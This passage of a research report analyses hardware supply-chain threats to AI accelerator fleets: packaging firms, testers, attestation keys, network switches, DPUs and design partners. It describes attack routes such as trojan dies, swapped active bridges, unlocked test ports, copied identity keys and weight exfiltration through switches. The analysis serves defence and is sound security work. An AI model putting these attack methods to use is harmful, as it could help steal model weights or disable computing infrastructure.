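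The main alternative for accelerators is Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), which joins dies through small pieces of silicon set into the substrate. In July, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Google had chosen a version called EMIB-T for its next TPU. By late August, *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) described Google's adoption of EMIB as confirmed.

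Forecasters disagree on when Google will adopt EMIB-T, a version of Intel's EMIB packaging. DIGITIMES expects TPU v9 to move to EMIB-T in the first half of 2028, whereas TrendForce expects Google to adopt it in 2027, according to udn's *英特爾 EMIB-T 量產推進 業界看有利台積電先進製程放量*. DIGITIMES also expects some of Amazon's Trainium 3 chips to use another version, EMIB-M, in the first half of 2027. TrendForce says only that Amazon is testing EMIB. Intel said in July that it was preparing for customers' 2027 production. Asianet Newsable reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has hinted that TSMC would help customers who couldn't get enough EMIB-T.

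A second packager gives a developer only limited protection. In a fleet split evenly between Nvidia GPUs packaged by TSMC and TPUs packaged by Intel, TSMC still fabricates all the compute dies, so {TSMC} remains a minimal cut set for a complete shutdown. Using Intel also adds another firm through which an attacker might steal a model.

### Parts with and without transistors

What a compromised packaging part could do depends mainly on whether it contains transistors. A passive part contains only wiring and sometimes capacitors. An active part also has transistors, so it can compare signals with a stored trigger and change what it passes on.

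The original CoWoS interposer is a passive sheet of silicon under all the dies. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia and AMD use for their accelerators, replaces most of that sheet with a cheaper wiring layer and keeps silicon only in small bridges between neighbouring dies. EMIB puts similar bridges in the substrate. The bridges are normally passive too, although they carry the traffic between processor and memory.

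Someone who alters passive wiring can break a connection, join two that should be separate, or make one wear out. For example, a narrowed power wire could make an accelerator fail early, and a contact above the wire could hide the flaw from X-rays until then. But passive wiring can't detect a trigger or selectively corrupt numbers.

Security researchers have proposed active interposers, which contain their own circuits, as a defence. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020) describes one that polices all communication between chiplets, small dies made to work together in one package. Williams (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, a survey of the same approach, describes monitors inside the interposer that enforce limits on memory access. A circuit that can block forbidden messages could also copy or change the ones it lets through, so the maker of an active interposer would have at least as much power over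 the data as the maker of an HBM base die. Williams also warns that the interposer may come from an untrusted supplier.

In October 2026, GlobalFoundries agreed to become a new supplier of silicon interposers to TSMC, making them at its plant in Malta, New York, under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Volume production is due to start in the first half of 2028, according to CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC*. GlobalFoundries will need the interposer's wiring layout but not the layout of the compute die.

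The company makes ordinary chips, so it knows how to put transistors on a wafer. Hiding them in an interposer would still be hard, because passive interposers are made without the production steps that create transistors. Adding those steps would require extra masks and a lot of extra processing, which many employees would see. A few insiders probably couldn't do this, though the company's management could.

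An attacker might instead make active bridges elsewhere and substitute them for the passive ones. Such a bridge could have the same outline as the original and would already be in the data path. It would need power and a working high-speed connection on both sides, and the attacker would need a way to get it into the packager's supply of parts. No published work appears to demonstrate this in an AI accelerator.

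### An extra die in the package

Criminals have already hidden an extra chip inside a finished product. In 2011, about 40 forged bank cards appeared, each containing two chips. In *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015) found that one was a genuine chip from a stolen card, and that the second was connected between the genuine chip and the shop's payment terminal and altered the communication between them.

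Suppose an intruder at a packaging firm tried something similar and hid a small die beside the HBM of a Rubin GPU. A bank card has only a handful of contacts, but each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, and at Rubin's top speed each line carries almost 11 billion bits per second. The extra die would have to receive and resend the data on every line the intruder wanted to control. The interposer would need new wiring, and the added delay might stop the memory from working.

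A die beside the data path could do much less. *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (2022) explains that earlier attacks on a chip's internal network could change only messages that passed through the trojan. A malicious chiplet isn't normally between another chiplet and the memory, so the paper instead considers attacks through the cache coherence messages that keep copies of the same data consistent. Those attacks use a chiplet that legitimately takes part in these exchanges, but nothing would address messages to a hidden die.

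Shutting down the accelerator would be easier, since the die would need only power, a timer and a connection to a line such as reset. An attacker might also use the die to try to read data through a test port, but designers normally lock those ports before sale.

The packager's engineers would also probably notice an attempt to reach a whole fleet. DIGITIMES' forecast implies that TSMC will get roughly ten accelerators from each CoWoS wafer in 2027, so reaching 100,000 accelerators would mean adding 100,000 unlisted dies to about 10,000 wafers and reprogramming the machines that place them. Money is unlikely to be the main barrier for a government. The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has estimated that hiding a chip costs in the low tens of thousands of dollars if fine wires connect it, and in the middle hundreds of thousands if it sits in a chip-sized package of its own. Margin Research's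 *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) relays these figures, which concern much simpler products than a CoWoS package.

### What X-rays and electrical tests can find

An extra die is large compared with the defects that packaging firms already look for. Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging* describes how manufacturers use X-rays to find solder joints that touch without properly connecting. But the packager normally runs the X-ray machines, so a buyer who suspects the packager needs to image some packages independently.

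An ordinary X-ray image shows all the layers of a package on top of one another. Xi and colleagues consider this insufficient for packages with many dies and recommend computed tomography (CT), which combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional one. Engineers have used high-resolution CT to examine the tiny solder joints inside HBM. 3D InCites' *Revealing the Invisible* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that the finest visible detail is about half the width of the X-ray source's spot. In 2022, the trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* noted that conventional machines could take hours or even days to find small defects in a large package.

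X-raying every accelerator would be too slow but, as with dies, a few samples would be enough to reveal a change made to nearly the whole fleet. The buyer would need a reliable list of the dies that should be there, but not a layout file. X-rays can damage memory, so it might be unwise to return the imaged accelerators to service.

An active bridge substituted for a passive one would be harder to see, because CT can show a part's outline without resolving its transistors. Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe a much sharper X-ray technique in *The Naked Chip*. They first used it to reconstruct the wiring in part of a 22 nm Intel processor without destroying it. A laboratory could also grind open a few bridges and look for transistors. This would be easier than checking a compute die, because a passive bridge should have none, so finding any would be suspicious even without a design drawing to compare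 against.

Electrical measurements offer a faster check. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) cites work by Mosavirik and colleagues, who measured how the power wiring of an FPGA responded to electrical signals. They detected added resistors and polishing of the chip's package. An extra die would also connect to the power wiring, so the method might find one, but there appears to be no published test on an accelerator with HBM.

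In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) propose screening every device by its power use and sending only the unusual ones for slower examination. Like other side-channel comparisons, the method needs clean devices, from which the software learns the normal pattern. They worked with microcontrollers, which are far simpler than GPUs.

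### Substrates, film and glass cloth

The substrate under the interposer is passive and made of copper wiring, insulating film and a stiff core. Substrate makers such as Taiwan's Unimicron know which contacts carry power and which carry signals out of the package. They could cause failures, but in a CoWoS package they have no access to the wires between processor and memory. With EMIB, those wires run through silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, so whoever makes and embeds the bridges must be trusted more. udn lists both Unimicron and ASE among the firms that stand to benefit from TSMC's and Intel's packaging. A developer that buys accelerators packaged by both companies may therefore still depend on some of the same suppliers.

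The materials come from even fewer firms. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto dominates the supply of the film that insulates the substrate's wiring layers. Another Japanese firm, Nittobo, is the leading maker of T-glass, a glass cloth that keeps large substrates from warping when heated. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that Nvidia secured T-glass and substrates early, while delays in getting critical components held back growth at companies such as Google.

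Both firms are supply bottlenecks, but chip buyers don't have to trust either one to prevent theft or corrupted computation, because film and glass cloth contain no circuits. However, Xi and colleagues note that someone with little specialist knowledge could change the recipe of a packaging material and make chips less reliable.

An attacker would have trouble targeting such a change, because the film maker sells to substrate makers and may not know which accelerator each roll will end up under. Packagers also heat and cool sample packages repeatedly to find weak materials, and film bad enough to ruin a fleet within a year might fail those tests.

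### Final test

Final test of packaged accelerators is taking longer with each generation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. The extra testing helps find manufacturing defects but hardly helps detect trojans with rare triggers.

The testing firm must be trusted separately because it can create a weakness without adding a circuit. It sets the chip's fuses, tiny links that a strong current permanently changes. Fuses can turn off faulty sections, lock the test ports and determine which startup software the chip will accept. If a tester left a port unlocked in every accelerator, an attacker would have a way in, and inspecting the chips under a microscope would reveal no foreign part. The designer could find the unlocked port by reading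 the fuse settings of some finished chips.

A dishonest tester could also delete measurements that might reveal someone else's trojan, such as an unexplained rise in power use. An independent tester is therefore a useful check on the packager, but the industry may be moving towards combining the two roles. ASE already does wafer-on-substrate packaging and wafer test for chips made by TSMC. In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects such firms to grow next in post-packaging tests and end-to-end packaging. If one company did all the packaging and testing, there would be fewer companies to trust, but nobody outside that company would check its work.

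### Copied identity keys

An accelerator can carry a secret key that identifies it. When the chip starts, it measures its own low-level software and signs a report with the key. A remote user then checks the signature against public keys that the maker collected during production. This process, called remote attestation, is meant to show that the user is connected to a genuine chip running approved software.

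One common way to install the key is injection, in which a machine outside the chip generates the key and burns it into fuses. Flashbots points out that whoever generates the key can keep a copy. This could be the chip's designer or the testing firm, and an intruder in either firm's systems could also copy the keys. Accelerator makers rarely disclose which firm generates the keys for a given chip.

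With a copied key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pose as the accelerator. The computer reports that it is a genuine chip running approved software and signs the report with the real key, so the remote check succeeds. If the user then encrypts model weights for that machine, the attacker can decrypt them. The real accelerator is unaltered, so comparing every transistor with the chip's design would not detect the attack.

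Keys are also much easier to collect than trojans are to build. At 32 bytes each, the keys of 100,000 accelerators would take up 3.2 megabytes, about the size of one photograph. The tester's reach for this attack is the share of the fleet whose keys pass through its machines, but a thief may need only one key.

An attacker with a copied key still has to get between the user and the real accelerator, for example by controlling part of the network or the company that operates the data centre. The key can't be used to disable the fleet or change its results. A copied key matters most to a developer that rents machines and relies on attestation to keep the operator away from its model. A developer that guards its own data centres needs attestation less, so it loses less if attestation fails.

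The chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise and store it where nothing outside can read it. Flashbots prefers this to injection, and also discusses circuits that derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Neither method uses an outside key generator that could keep a copy, but someone who handles a chip before its protections are active might still extract the key.

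The maker also needs a correct list of public keys. If the testing firm compiles that list, an intruder there could add a key that belongs to no accelerator, and a computer holding the matching secret would pass as a genuine accelerator. The designer could catch this by comparing the number of keys with the number of chips shipped. An intruder who replaced a real chip's entry would keep the count right, but that chip would fail its check.

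## Switch chips, network cards and DPUs

Stolen weights normally have to leave a cluster through its network chips, so uncompromised network chips might stop a malicious accelerator from leaking them. Whether a developer can rely on this depends on who makes the network chips and whether those chips can read the data.

### Scale-up and scale-out networks

The scale-up network connects the accelerators in one rack or pod so closely that they can work almost as one machine, and the scale-out network connects the racks. Nvidia's newest systems use NVLink 6 switches for scale-up and Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches for scale-out, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nvidia also offers Quantum scale-out switches, which use InfiniBand, a networking standard that became popular in supercomputers.

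Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* gives the NVLink 6 speed as 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU. The two ConnectX-9 chips that serve each GPU together carry about 0.4 terabytes per second (both figures count both directions). Software therefore keeps the heaviest traffic inside the rack where it can.

Buyers of an Nvidia rack have no alternative to Nvidia's scale-up switch, but other accelerators can use Ethernet chips for the same job. Broadcom (2026) says one of its Tomahawk 6 chips can directly connect 512 accelerators. The market research firm Dell'Oro Group expected sales of Ethernet switches for scale-up networks to begin in the second half of 2026, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. Broadcom's Jericho 4 is designed for longer links, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a chip for joining more than a million accelerators across several data centres.

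### Designers and foundries

The best evidence about who makes Nvidia's network chips comes from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in August 2025 that Nvidia had sent TSMC the finished designs of six chips for the Rubin generation. Taipei Times (2025) reports that they included the scale-up switch, a networking chip, a network switch and silicon photonics processors, which handle data as light. The *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report names TSMC and Samsung as foundries but doesn't specify which chips each one makes.

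Huang did not mention the BlueField-4 DPU, but a later news story copied on SemiWiki counts it among the six. BlueField-4 contains a ConnectX-9, so Huang's statement probably covers at least its networking half.

Broadcom's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025 says TSMC made about 95% of the wafers Broadcom bought from outside manufacturers. It also says Broadcom designs most products for one specific process, typically at a single plant or foundry. The annual report doesn't list foundries by chip, but Particle.news' *Broadcom Begins Shipping Tomahawk6 Switch for Next-Gen AI Networks* says Tomahawk 6 uses TSMC's 3 nm process.

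For several other designers, the table relies on an opinion piece in Semiconductor Engineering, which says TSMC makes essentially all the logic chips in AI data centres, including switches. Samsung makes Groq 3, so this is no longer true of every accelerator. "Probably" in the table marks an inference and doesn't mean the designer keeps its foundry secret.

| Chip family | Designer | Main use | Foundry | Basis |
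|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink switch (NVSwitch) | Nvidia | Scale-up switch | TSMC | Nvidia's chief executive |
| Spectrum | Nvidia | Scale-out Ethernet switch | TSMC | Nvidia's chief executive |
| Quantum | Nvidia | Scale-out InfiniBand switch | Probably TSMC | Industry-wide claim |
| Tomahawk | Broadcom | Scale-out switch, sometimes scale-up | TSMC | Press report and Broadcom's 95% figure |
| Jericho | Broadcom | Links between data centres | Probably TSMC | Broadcom's 95% figure |
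| Silicon One | Cisco | Scale-out switch | Probably TSMC | Industry-wide claim |
| Teralynx | Marvell | Scale-out switch | Probably TSMC | Industry-wide claim |
| ConnectX | Nvidia | NIC | TSMC | Nvidia's chief executive |
| BlueField | Nvidia | DPU | TSMC | Press report |
| Thor | Broadcom | NIC | Probably TSMC | Broadcom's 95% figure |
| Pensando | AMD | NIC and DPU | Probably TSMC | Industry-wide claim |
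| Nitro | Amazon | DPU | Probably TSMC | Industry-wide claim |
| Infrastructure processing unit | Intel and Google | DPU | Intel or TSMC | Intel has its own plants but also uses TSMC |

These chips may also share a packager. Wallstreetcn's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, citing Morgan Stanley, says that Nvidia's Quantum and Spectrum chips use a form of CoWoS packaging and that Broadcom's Tomahawk line is moving to CoWoS.

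### Market shares

Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of sales of data-centre switches for AI clusters in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). Nvidia and the Canadian manufacturer Celestica together had nearly 50% of the Ethernet sales. Lightwave reports that Celestica ranked first in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco.

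This ranking counts companies that sell complete switches, which may contain another company's chip. Celestica builds many of its switches around Broadcom chips, and MarketMinute's *The Backbone of the Million GPU Cluster* (2025) says Arista's switches use them too. A developer that buys from both companies may therefore still depend on a single chip designer. Cisco designs its own chips, and its Silicon One G300 powers its new N9000 and 8000 switches, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026).

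Rallies' *Broadcom Debuts Quantum-Safe Gen8 128G Fibre Channel Platforms* cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that Broadcom has about 80% of the market for high-speed Ethernet switching and routing chips. This is the best available figure for the chips themselves, but it is weak. The article gives Tomahawk 6 an eighth of its actual speed, so its other numbers may be unreliable, and the 80% probably covers more than AI clusters. If Nvidia had half of the combined share that Dell'Oro reported, its own chips would be in about a quarter of the Ethernet switches sold for AI clusters, by value, leaving Broadcom at most three-quarters.

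Ethernet shares also leave out InfiniBand and NVLink. Nvidia reported data-centre networking revenue of $14.8 billion for the first quarter of its fiscal 2027, about three times as much as a year earlier. This revenue includes NVLink, InfiniBand, network cards and cables as well as Ethernet switches. Nvidia attributed the 142% growth in its networking revenue in the previous fiscal year to NVLink, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

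The accelerators in a fleet are a better guide to who supplies its network cards than market share is. Customers can't replace the ConnectX-9 chips in a Vera Rubin rack with another company's, so an attack through Nvidia's network cards could reach every Vera Rubin rack in a fleet. Broadcom's Thor and AMD's Pensando cards compete mainly for servers with other accelerators or older Nvidia designs.

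### What a switch chip handles

A switch ASIC reads the address on each packet, chooses an outgoing port and sends the packet on. It doesn't normally need to read the contents, but a trojan in the chip could read them if they aren't encrypted.

A very large cluster needs few switch chips. Broadcom says Tomahawk 6 can connect about 128,000 accelerators with only two layers of switches. In the standard arrangement, each chip has 512 ports, and each lower-layer chip uses 256 for accelerators and 256 for the upper layer. Serving 131,072 accelerators takes 512 chips in the lower layer and 256 in the upper layer, for a total of 768. Each accelerator then has one 200-gigabit-per-second link. Running Rubin GPUs at their full scale-out speed would take eight such networks side by side, or about 6,100 switch chips for the cluster.

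A single altered chip in the lower layer could read unencrypted traffic from 256 accelerators. A chip in the upper layer would handle traffic from the whole cluster, but if the network spreads packets evenly, it would receive only about one in 256 of the packets sent between lower switches. Reassembling a model from those fragments would be much harder.

The traffic also doesn't always contain weights. In one common training method, each accelerator stores only part of the model and fetches the rest from other accelerators at every step, so the weights cross the network repeatedly. But when a finished model serves users from a single rack, its weights mostly stay in the rack after loading, and the scale-out switches carry mainly requests and replies.

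A switch chip has far too little memory to store a large model, so a trojan would have to forward copies immediately. Many switch chips already have a mirroring function that copies selected packets to another port for monitoring. A trojan that misused this function would need less new circuitry, but the copies would still have to leave the building, and an operator might notice the extra traffic.

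A trojan could shut down a cluster by no longer forwarding packets after a set time. A developer that used Broadcom switches in one building and Cisco switches in another could lose one building and keep the other, although a training run that spanned both would stop.

### What a DPU controls

A DPU can do much more to a server than a switch can. In many clouds, it makes remote storage look like a local disk, including the server's boot disk. It also controls which other machines the server may contact and keeps customers' traffic separate. A malicious DPU could give the server altered startup software or open a connection between two customers that should be isolated.

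Weights often pass through the DPU on their way from storage to the accelerators. If the DPU decrypts them, it has both the readable weights and the outside connection needed to steal a model. An attacker would then need to compromise only the DPU's designer, and not an accelerator or memory supplier.

An attacker who could sign an altered software update with the vendor's key might compromise many DPUs at once without a hardware trojan, though the operator could remove that software later.

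Amazon designs its own Nitro chips, so it doesn't need an outside DPU designer for servers that use them. A developer that rents those servers has to trust Amazon as the chip designer, but it already has to trust Amazon as the data centre operator.

### Encrypted traffic

The protection encryption gives depends on where it happens. Link encryption, such as the MACsec standard for Ethernet, encrypts data on a single cable, and the switch at the far end decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next cable. This protects against someone tapping the fibre but leaves the data readable inside every switch. Broadcom's Jericho 4 can apply MACsec to its long-distance links, but operators must still trust the chip's designer and foundry because the chip handles the unencrypted data.

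With end-to-end encryption, the sending machine encrypts the packet and only the receiving machine can decrypt it, so the switches between them can't read its contents. If the encryption includes an authentication code, the receiver will also reject a packet that a switch has changed. Ordinary network checksums, like the error-correcting codes for HBM, don't provide this protection because they have no secret key.

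The switches can still read addresses and measure packet sizes and timing. Training repeats similar exchanges at every step, so this data might reveal how long a step takes and which machines work together. A switch can also delay or drop packets, whether or not they are encrypted.

If the network card encrypts the traffic, it handles both the unencrypted data and the key. A malicious card could leak the 32-byte key through small changes in packet timing, and someone recording the encrypted traffic could then read it. Encrypting in the accelerator or host processor would keep the unencrypted data off the card, but might slow the exchange.

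Encryption also conflicts with switches that add partial sums, as NVLink 6 switches and some InfiniBand switches do. Adding two numbers encrypted in the ordinary way doesn't produce their encrypted sum, so the switch needs the unencrypted numbers. Nvidia advertises that a Vera Rubin rack protects data across its processors, GPUs and NVLink connections, but a switch must still be trusted with the numbers it adds.

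Amazon says some of its server types use Nitro hardware to encrypt traffic between machines automatically. Google developed PSP, an encryption protocol that network cards can run at high speed, for its own data centres. Operators of dedicated training networks have traditionally left traffic unencrypted and relied on physical isolation. Few AI developers say publicly which approach they use, so outsiders can't rule out that the switches in a training cluster can read its traffic.

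### A second barrier to theft

If a trojan in a GPU tries to send weights to an attacker, an uncompromised switch or network card will forward the packets as long as their destination is allowed. Network chips can help stop this only if the developer uses them to enforce a strict rule, such as a short list of permitted destinations and a limit on outgoing data.

The chips that enforce the rule must also be unable to read the weights. Otherwise an attacker can steal the model by compromising those chips alone, and a second chip designer adds another way to steal it. If the GPU or host processor encrypts the weights before they reach the network, an attacker needs both a way to obtain readable data and a way past the rule.

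Nvidia can supply the GPU, scale-up switch, network card, DPU and scale-out switch for one cluster. An intruder with access to all of Nvidia's designs could compromise both the GPU and the barrier. A developer that puts Nvidia GPUs behind DPUs and switches from other designers separates the two at the design stage. If TSMC fabricates all of those chips, though, TSMC alone is still a minimal cut set. An intruder there would have to alter two customers' layouts instead of one, which is more work but may not require a second break-in.

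Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any given chip designer and a 2% chance of compromising TSMC, which makes both the GPU and the barrier, and that these compromises are independent. If one company designs both chips, the chance of theft is about 6.9%. If different companies design them, it falls to about 2.2%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from TSMC.

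If a less careful foundry, with a 10% chance of compromise, makes the barrier's chips, the chance of theft falls to about 1%, because the attacker has to compromise both the GPU's suppliers and the barrier's. In the earlier example, using a weaker second foundry for half of the accelerators raised the chance of theft, because compromising either foundry was enough to steal the model.

Changing foundries would be difficult for the fastest switches but may be practical at the edge of the cluster. A cluster used only for training has little reason to send much data out of the building. At 1 megabit per second, copying one terabyte would take about three months, and a chip made on a much older process can handle that speed. The developer could therefore limit outgoing traffic with a simple device whose chip comes from a designer and foundry that supply nothing else in the cluster. The limit would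 be harder to apply where a model serves millions of users, because the model's replies need more bandwidth and could hide stolen data. It would also fail if any other connection, including the separate management network, bypassed the device.

### Google's optical circuit switches

Google's TPU pods use optical circuit switches, which don't process packets, for part of the path between chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest TPU v7 pod has 9,216 chips. Google groups them into 144 blocks of 64 and connects the blocks through these switches. Tiny movable mirrors in each switch steer light from one fibre to another. The light is never converted to an electrical signal inside the switch, so no chip there can read an address, detect a trigger in the data or change a number.

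The mirrors still need control electronics and software, and an intruder who compromised those could disconnect the blocks and stop the pod. Stealing data would be harder, because a mirror sends its beam to one fibre at a time, so redirecting the beam to an attacker would cut off the intended receiver. A hidden optical splitter could divert part of the light without breaking the connection, but someone would have to add one for each fibre, and an inspector could look for them.

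Using mirrors removes a switch-chip designer and its foundry from this part of the path. But the TPUs then have to route the packets, using circuits on a die that TSMC makes. The optical modules at the ends of the fibres also contain chips that handle the data, and traffic that leaves the pod through the ordinary data-centre network still passes through packet switches. The mirrors cannot block attacks from a malicious TPU, because they forward whatever light they receive.

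## Design partners and licensed circuit blocks

A cloud company that wants its own accelerator usually hires a design partner to help produce the layout file, and both license ready-made circuits from other firms. Any of these outsiders could add a trojan before the foundry receives the file, and comparing the finished die with the file would not reveal it.

### What the customer hands over

How much a cloud company must trust its design partner depends on how much of the circuit description it writes itself. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, report that Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, did the logic design of Trainium3, while the Taiwanese firm Alchip did the physical layout and designed the package. So Annapurna gave Alchip a description of what the chip should compute, and Alchip turned it into a drawing of the chip's circuits.

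Annapurna can check much of that work. Design software can extract the logic gates from a finished layout and prove that they compute the same functions as the original code. The proof covers every possible input, so it would expose an added comparator however rare its trigger was. A wire thin enough to wear out early would need a separate check, and a tampered copy of the software could report a false match. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether its own engineers repeat Alchip's checks.

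Patel and colleagues also describe two versions of Trainium3 with separate mask sets. Alchip owns one set and buys those chips from TSMC. Annapurna owns the other, which is used for most of the production. An intruder who altered only the file for Alchip's masks would affect the smaller part of the fleet. If both versions come from the same layout, an earlier change to that layout could affect the whole fleet.

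Google gives its partner a larger role. Business Today's *How Google is quietly planning to take on Nvidia* reports that Google keeps control of the TPU's architecture, while Broadcom does "full-stack" work that includes power management and advanced packaging. When a partner contributes its own circuits, the customer may have no code to compare them with, so Google could check everything it wrote and still have to trust Broadcom for the rest.

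Established chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD do most of the design work themselves and license only some circuit blocks. Semiconductor Engineering suggests that more cloud companies could do the same by buying a design firm, as Amazon did with Annapurna, and dealing directly with TSMC. They would then no longer need a design partner, but would still rely on the companies that license circuit blocks.

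Contracts don't always fit these patterns. In March, Alchip (2026) advertised its own circuits for connecting dies, so a partner hired for layout may also supply part of the logic. Alchip's *AI Elevates Production Management's Importance in the ASIC Value Chain* (2026) describes a service that continues after layout, through manufacturing, inventory and logistics. A partner that places the order with the foundry can also influence which file the foundry receives.

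The design partner's own suppliers also matter. Alchip (2026) announced in June that it was expanding its use of Amazon's cloud for layout, verification and preparation for manufacturing. An intruder who controlled those machines might reach the designs of several Alchip customers. This reliance on Amazon adds little risk for Trainium, since its users already have to trust Amazon, but other customers might not expect Amazon's cloud to be a shared point of compromise.

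### Current partnerships

Partnerships change from one chip generation to the next, so the table dates each claim. Tom's Hardware is the source for most chips, and Patel and colleagues are the source for Trainium. The entry for the upgraded TPU v9 is a claim by the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, reported in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Dips Premarket After Breakout Week*.

| Accelerator | Customer | Design partner | Date of report |
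|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 | Google | Broadcom and MediaTek | May 2026 |
| Upgraded TPU v9 | Google | MediaTek alone | June 2026 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | Marvell | December 2025 |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | Alchip | December 2025 |
| Trainium4 | Amazon | Alchip for layout, with other firms | December 2025 |
| First accelerators | OpenAI | Broadcom | May 2026 |
| MTIA | Meta | Broadcom | May 2026 |
| Maia | Microsoft | Marvell | May 2026 |

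Google renewed its agreement with Broadcom through 2031 in April 2026, and in June Kuo named MediaTek as the exclusive partner for the upgraded TPU v9. Both can be true if Google assigns different chips to different partners. In late August, *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) described Broadcom and MediaTek as the current design suppliers and said the list was growing. *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密* (郑, 2026) mentions a rumour that AMD will join them for the tenth generation.

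Marvell's role is better documented. The Decoder's *Google plans nearly two million new AI chips* reported in April that Google was in talks with Marvell, partly to depend less on Broadcom, which charges high fees for each TPU. Marvell confirmed a deal in August. Business Standard's *Marvell Tech gives Google right to buy up to $12.2 billion* (2026) says it covers inference accelerators, network interface controllers and memory interface controllers, among other chips. But Asianet Newsable's *MRVL Stock Keeps Climbing As CEO Shrugs Off Qualcomm-Amazon Threat* says Marvell doesn't expect more substantial revenue from the deal until 2029, so its chips will probably be in only a small part of Google's fleet before then.

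Reports differ on Marvell's role in Trainium. Tom's Hardware still named it as Amazon's partner in May 2026, and Epoch AI lists both Marvell and Alchip. Patel and colleagues say that Marvell designed Trainium2 but took too long and had trouble with the interposer, so Alchip won the contract for Trainium3. They think Trainium3 may still contain a few of Marvell's interface circuits. The accounts are consistent if they describe different generations, and a fleet that contains both generations depends on both partners.

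Later evidence favours Alchip as the main partner. Alchip (2026) said in August that it had begun shipping a 3 nm accelerator to a North American customer in May, though it didn't name Amazon. In December 2026, UDN's *亞馬遜自研AI晶片效能佳 台鏈沾光* named Alchip as Amazon's design partner and put Trainium4's launch in the second half of 2027. In a deal announced in September, Amazon also hired Qualcomm for other inference and networking chips.

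Tom's Hardware says Broadcom and Marvell control roughly 95% of the market for helping to design custom AI chips. That is hard to reconcile with Alchip's work on Trainium3 and MediaTek's on the TPU, so the figure may describe earlier sales. Broadcom's share of packaging capacity is a better indicator of its position. 郑 quotes a TrendForce analyst who expects Broadcom's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to rise from 13% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, mostly for TPUs.

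Some of these firms own shares in one another. Nvidia has invested $2 billion in Marvell, and Google may buy up to $12.2 billion of Marvell's shares. These stakes are weak evidence of a common cause, because a small shareholder normally has no access to design files. TSMC has a closer link to Global Unichip (GUC), another Taiwanese design-service company, as its largest shareholder. A cloud company that hired GUC to keep layout separate from fabrication would therefore get less independence than it would expect from two unrelated companies.

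### Blocks that arrive as code or as layout

Accelerators and host processors contain many licensed blocks. These are among the most common:

| Block | Purpose | Well-known sellers | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed serial link | Sends data to other chips | Synopsys, Cadence | Finished layout |
| Memory interface | Connects the chip to HBM or other DRAM | Synopsys, Cadence, Rambus | Controller as code, wire drivers as layout |
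| Processor core | Runs control software | Arm | Usually code |
| Security module | Stores keys, encrypts data, checks startup software | Rambus, Synopsys, Arm | Usually code |

If a block arrives as readable code, the buyer can inspect it, simulate it and use its own software to turn it into gates. Doing this thoroughly would remove the need to trust the seller, but a large processor core takes a lot of code to describe, and a trojan might need only a few lines. Some sellers also encrypt their code so that design software can process it but engineers can't read it.

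Serial links and memory drivers are usually sold as finished layout, because their circuits depend on the exact shapes in the layout and on one foundry's process. The buyer may receive only the block's outline, the positions of its contacts and a model of its behaviour. The foundry then inserts the real layout in a step called IP merge. In that case even the chip's designer has no complete drawing of the chip, and a laboratory that photographed the die would have nothing to compare the block with. The buyer therefore has to trust the seller, whereas a buyer of readable code can reduce that dependence.

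Synopsys licensed the serial links in Trainium3 to Amazon. They use 144 lanes of PCIe, a standard for connecting chips, and carry about 1.2 terabytes per second in each direction to other accelerators. A trojan in the links could cut those connections, or change partial results unless the accelerator authenticated the data first, because PCIe's ordinary error checks, like HBM's, don't use a secret key.

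Several competitors can use the same licensed core in their chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon's Graviton5 and Microsoft's Cobalt 200 both use Arm's Neoverse V3 core, and Google's Axion uses the earlier V2. A trojan in the V3 code could reach the host processors of two cloud companies, but engineers at both would have a chance to find it.

Security modules are small but handle especially valuable data. In Semiconductor Engineering, Mike Borza of Synopsys describes memory-encryption units placed next to the memory controller. He says security experts generally consider encryption risky without integrity protection, which detects altered data, but some designers omit it because of its cost. A trojan could make the module's supposedly random keys predictable to an attacker. The module would still encrypt and decrypt data correctly, so it would pass ordinary functional tests.

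### Searching a block for trojans

Buyers of readable code can use machine learning to look for suspicious patterns. In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) turned circuit descriptions into graphs and trained neural networks to recognise trojans in them. On their own dataset, the method found 92.3% of the trojans, and 98.66% of its alarms were correct.

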